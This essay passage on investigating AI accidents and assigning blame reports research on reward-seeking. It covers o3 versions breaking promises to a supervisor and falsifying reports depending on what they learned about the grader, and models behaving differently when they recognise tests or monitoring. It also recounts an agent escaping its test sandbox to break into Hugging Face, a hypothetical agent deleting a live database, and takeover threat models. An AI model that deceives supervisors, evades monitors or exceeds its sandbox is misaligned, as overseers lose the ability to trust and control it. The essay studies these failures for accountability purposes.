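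Researchers are also trying to work out which traits a given kind of training will favour. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes an AI system more likely to reason about how to get a high score. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, so it can be useful more often than a trick that works on only one kind. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. If these methods become reliable, developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen what their training would produce.

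### Honesty that depended on the grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever scores well behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models had learned about the grader. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

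Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of programming and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If each copy adopted the style it associated with graders, the model was putting graders' preferences ahead of users'. The researchers taught these preferences through training rather than stating them in the request, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

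They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users sometimes still favoured the grader. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions favoured the grader more, while their choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

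In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

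In each case the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it expected a reward for honesty, and much less honest when it didn't. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

These experiments are the best evidence here that training can produce an objective its developers didn't intend, but they cover one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released product would behave. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

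An outside attempt to repeat the result, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their method working, and warned that a negative result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. The Olmo result might also mean that the model's training didn't encourage reward-seeking. Either way, the evidence doesn't justify assuming that every model trained by reinforcement learning has this objective.

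Training can also improve behaviour. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations made a model behave better on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. This matters for blame because a design is easier to call defective if the maker had a better alternative, and developers don't yet seem to have one that works on every model.

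### Where the comparison breaks down

The difference between the plungers in two of General Motors' ignition switches was obvious once somebody took the switches apart, and NASA's engineers could at least search Toyota's software line by line. Nobody can find a language model's objective that way, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers. Researchers can detect some traces of it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of one Claude model and found signs that it was representing a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the request nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. But such a trace doesn't establish what the model would do in a different situation.

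AI models also change much faster than cars or aircraft. A Cobalt owner's complaint from 2005 was still useful in 2012, because the car still had the same switch. A company may replace a chatbot's model before anyone investigates a complaint about it. The early and late versions of o3 came from the same training run, yet what they had learned about the grader affected their honesty very differently. If a company updates a model without changing its name, investigators may combine reports about two different designs, as General Motors' investigators did when the new switch kept the old part number.

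A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model than about a radiotherapy machine. The Therac-25's software did the same thing for an AECL engineer as for a hospital operator who typed at the same speed. But in one example from Højmark and colleagues, a request stated both the grader's preferences and the users', and GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the style the users preferred.

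The most serious difference is that some AI accidents might leave nobody able to investigate them. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators were still able to ground the aircraft. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how AI systems that pursue high scores might eventually take control away from people, and acknowledges that this is speculative. The harms now in dispute don't involve such a loss of control. But if one is possible, people can't rely on a second to reveal the cause and would have to learn from smaller incidents.

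### One incident, two explanations

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions for the test.

Alexander Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, uses this incident to distinguish reward-seeking from *reward-hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles for points. The boat was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. Meinke argues that training surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face,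 so the agent must have worked out for itself that doing so would raise its score.

That inference is plausible, but Sam (2026) points out in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that some people see the laboratories' incidents as evidence of slapdash security and testing. Both explanations can be true, because a better barrier might have stopped the agent whatever it was trying to achieve. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is also more cautious than Meinke about motives. It describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

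The incident does show that AI is in some ways easier to investigate than older machines. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. Investigators of the Pittsburgh 737 and the Therac-25 had far less to work with. Investigators can also copy a model exactly and give the copy the same request thousands of times, which they could never do with a dead pilot or a burnt rudder valve.

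These advantages depend on somebody keeping records, including the exact version of the model, its instructions and the tools it could use. Kroll and colleagues note that programming tools automatically save the history of the software, but companies record their reasons for changing its goals haphazardly, if at all. The maker usually controls the model and the logs, so an injured user may need a court order to get them.

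### Replaying an accident

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent deletes a live database. The agent's maker calls this user error. Investigators could test that explanation by building a harmless copy of the system and trying the same model with different users, then the same request with different models.

For the first comparison, twenty other engineers write their own requests for the same task, and the agent attempts each request 50 times. For the second, an older version of the agent and a competitor's agent each attempt the original request 1,000 times. The results might look like this.

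| Request | Agent | Runs | Deletions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | The one in the accident | 1,000 | 62 |
| From twenty other engineers | The one in the accident | 1,000 | 54 |
| Original | Its older version | 1,000 | 6 |
| Original | A competitor's | 1,000 | 4 |

The wording of the original request seems to have made little difference, since the gap between 62 and 54 deletions is smaller than its standard error of about 10 and could easily be due to chance. Investigators would still need to check that the 54 deletions didn't all come from one or two engineers' requests. The choice of agent made a large difference, since the gap between 62 and 6 is about seven standard errors. "User error" would then be a poor explanation, even though the agent deleted nothing in about 94 per cent of runs.

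Different counts could support the maker. If the other engineers' requests led to only three deletions, and all the agents deleted the database about 60 times when given the original request, the wording would probably be to blame, perhaps because the engineer had told the agent to wipe everything and start again. This kind of test could settle much of the argument over Kiro, but probably only Amazon could run it.

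The test can't identify the agent's objective. The agent might delete the database because training rewarded it for finishing tasks without asking questions. It might also have mistaken the live database for a spare copy, or been given a bad description of the delete command in its instructions. Any of these causes could produce the same counts, but only the first involves a faulty objective. To narrow them down, investigators could clearly label the database as live. If the deletions stopped, the agent had probably been missing information. If they continued, investigators could vary what the agent had learned about its grader, as in the o3 experiments.

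Comparing models also fails if they all have the same fault. In the 1940s, replacing one altimeter with another that had the same three pointers would not have shown that the dial was the problem. If an agent deletes nothing in 1,000 replays, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 by a standard statistical rule, or about 3,000 deletions in a million tasks. Even this limit assumes that the agent behaves the same way in replays as it does at work.

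Long conversations are harder to replay than single tasks. Investigators can give a chatbot the first 200 messages of a real conversation and see how it replies. But if the reply differs from the original, they can't know what the person would have written back.

### Is alignment the wrong place to look?

Kroll and colleagues would object that much of this effort is misdirected. They see safety as a property of the whole system, which includes the company, its incentives, the product's users and the people the product affects. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so testing or improving one component can't establish that the system is safe. They class *alignment*, making a model behave as its developers intend, as a fix to one component. A well-aligned model could still do harm if a police force used it for abusive surveillance, and greater accuracy might make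 the harm worse.

Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too novel for ordinary safety science. Engineers have long dealt with software that behaves in surprising ways. Large internet companies keep complicated, constantly changing services running by rehearsing failures, studying failures afterwards and agreeing in advance how much unreliability will halt new features. Kroll and colleagues want AI companies to adopt similar habits and to give internal critics enough power to stop a release. They expect regulation to be necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

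Kroll and colleagues' argument applies directly to operator blame. A worker who has to check an AI system's output can become a moral crumple zone, as when a nurse gets the blame for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. A better-aligned chatbot might make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't give the nurse more time or information to catch the rest. Kroll and colleagues also think speculation about future AI draws attention away from people already harmed by existing systems.

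Much of this is convincing. Vasquez's lapse in Tempe was so dangerous partly because Uber had removed the second person from the car, and no improvement to the software's objective would have put that person back. But Kroll and colleagues sometimes go too far in defending operators. They write that the investigation of Chernobyl uncovered no deviation from procedure, although INSAG-7 found that the operators had broken the rule on the reactivity margin.

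One of their own examples also suggests that objectives matter. An American healthcare system used a model to decide which patients needed extra care. The model predicted each patient's costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Kroll and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure to perceive a risk, but it was also a case of misalignment, and finding it required examining the model's target.

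Dobbe shares most of their outlook. Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that operator error is a product of the environment, so reducing it means changing that environment. But Dobbe's method also shows why system-level analysis must include objectives. Dobbe treats an AI system as a controller, something that acts on a process to achieve a result. The analyst identifies what goal and safety limits the system must meet, what it can change, what it can observe, and how it represents the process it controls.

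The shop's chatbot described earlier learned to discourage customers from asking for a human. An analyst might record its goal as resolving complaints, and might also notice that it can't observe whether a customer who leaves is satisfied, which is useful to know. But an analyst who assumes the recorded goal is the one the chatbot actually pursues will miss the main hazard.

Reward-seeking makes the analyst's task harder. Unlike a boiler fitted with a pressure gauge, a reward-seeking model may change its behavior when a monitor is added. It could behave well where it expects monitoring and badly elsewhere, so the analyst can't treat the monitor as a separate safeguard. Kroll and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether Leveson's methods need changing for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures. The o3 results are a good reason to think they do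 need changing.

A company can still make a model safer without understanding its objective. The Therac-25 needed a hardware interlock whether or not anyone had found all the software errors. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever its objective. Interlocks help less when the harm comes from a chatbot's words, because a chatbot has to produce words to be useful.

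### When the user means harm

Someone who deliberately uses AI to hurt people is a cause of the harm. The model may have been pursuing the objective its developers intended, which was to be helpful, so the attack alone is not evidence that the objective was faulty.

Replays can help establish whether the maker left out a reasonable safeguard. Suppose a chatbot gives an attacker useful instructions in 900 out of 1,000 replays, while two competing chatbots do so in fewer than 20. That would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, unless the competitors achieved this by refusing many innocent requests. It would not show that the attack would have failed without the chatbot, since the attacker might have found the same instructions elsewhere.
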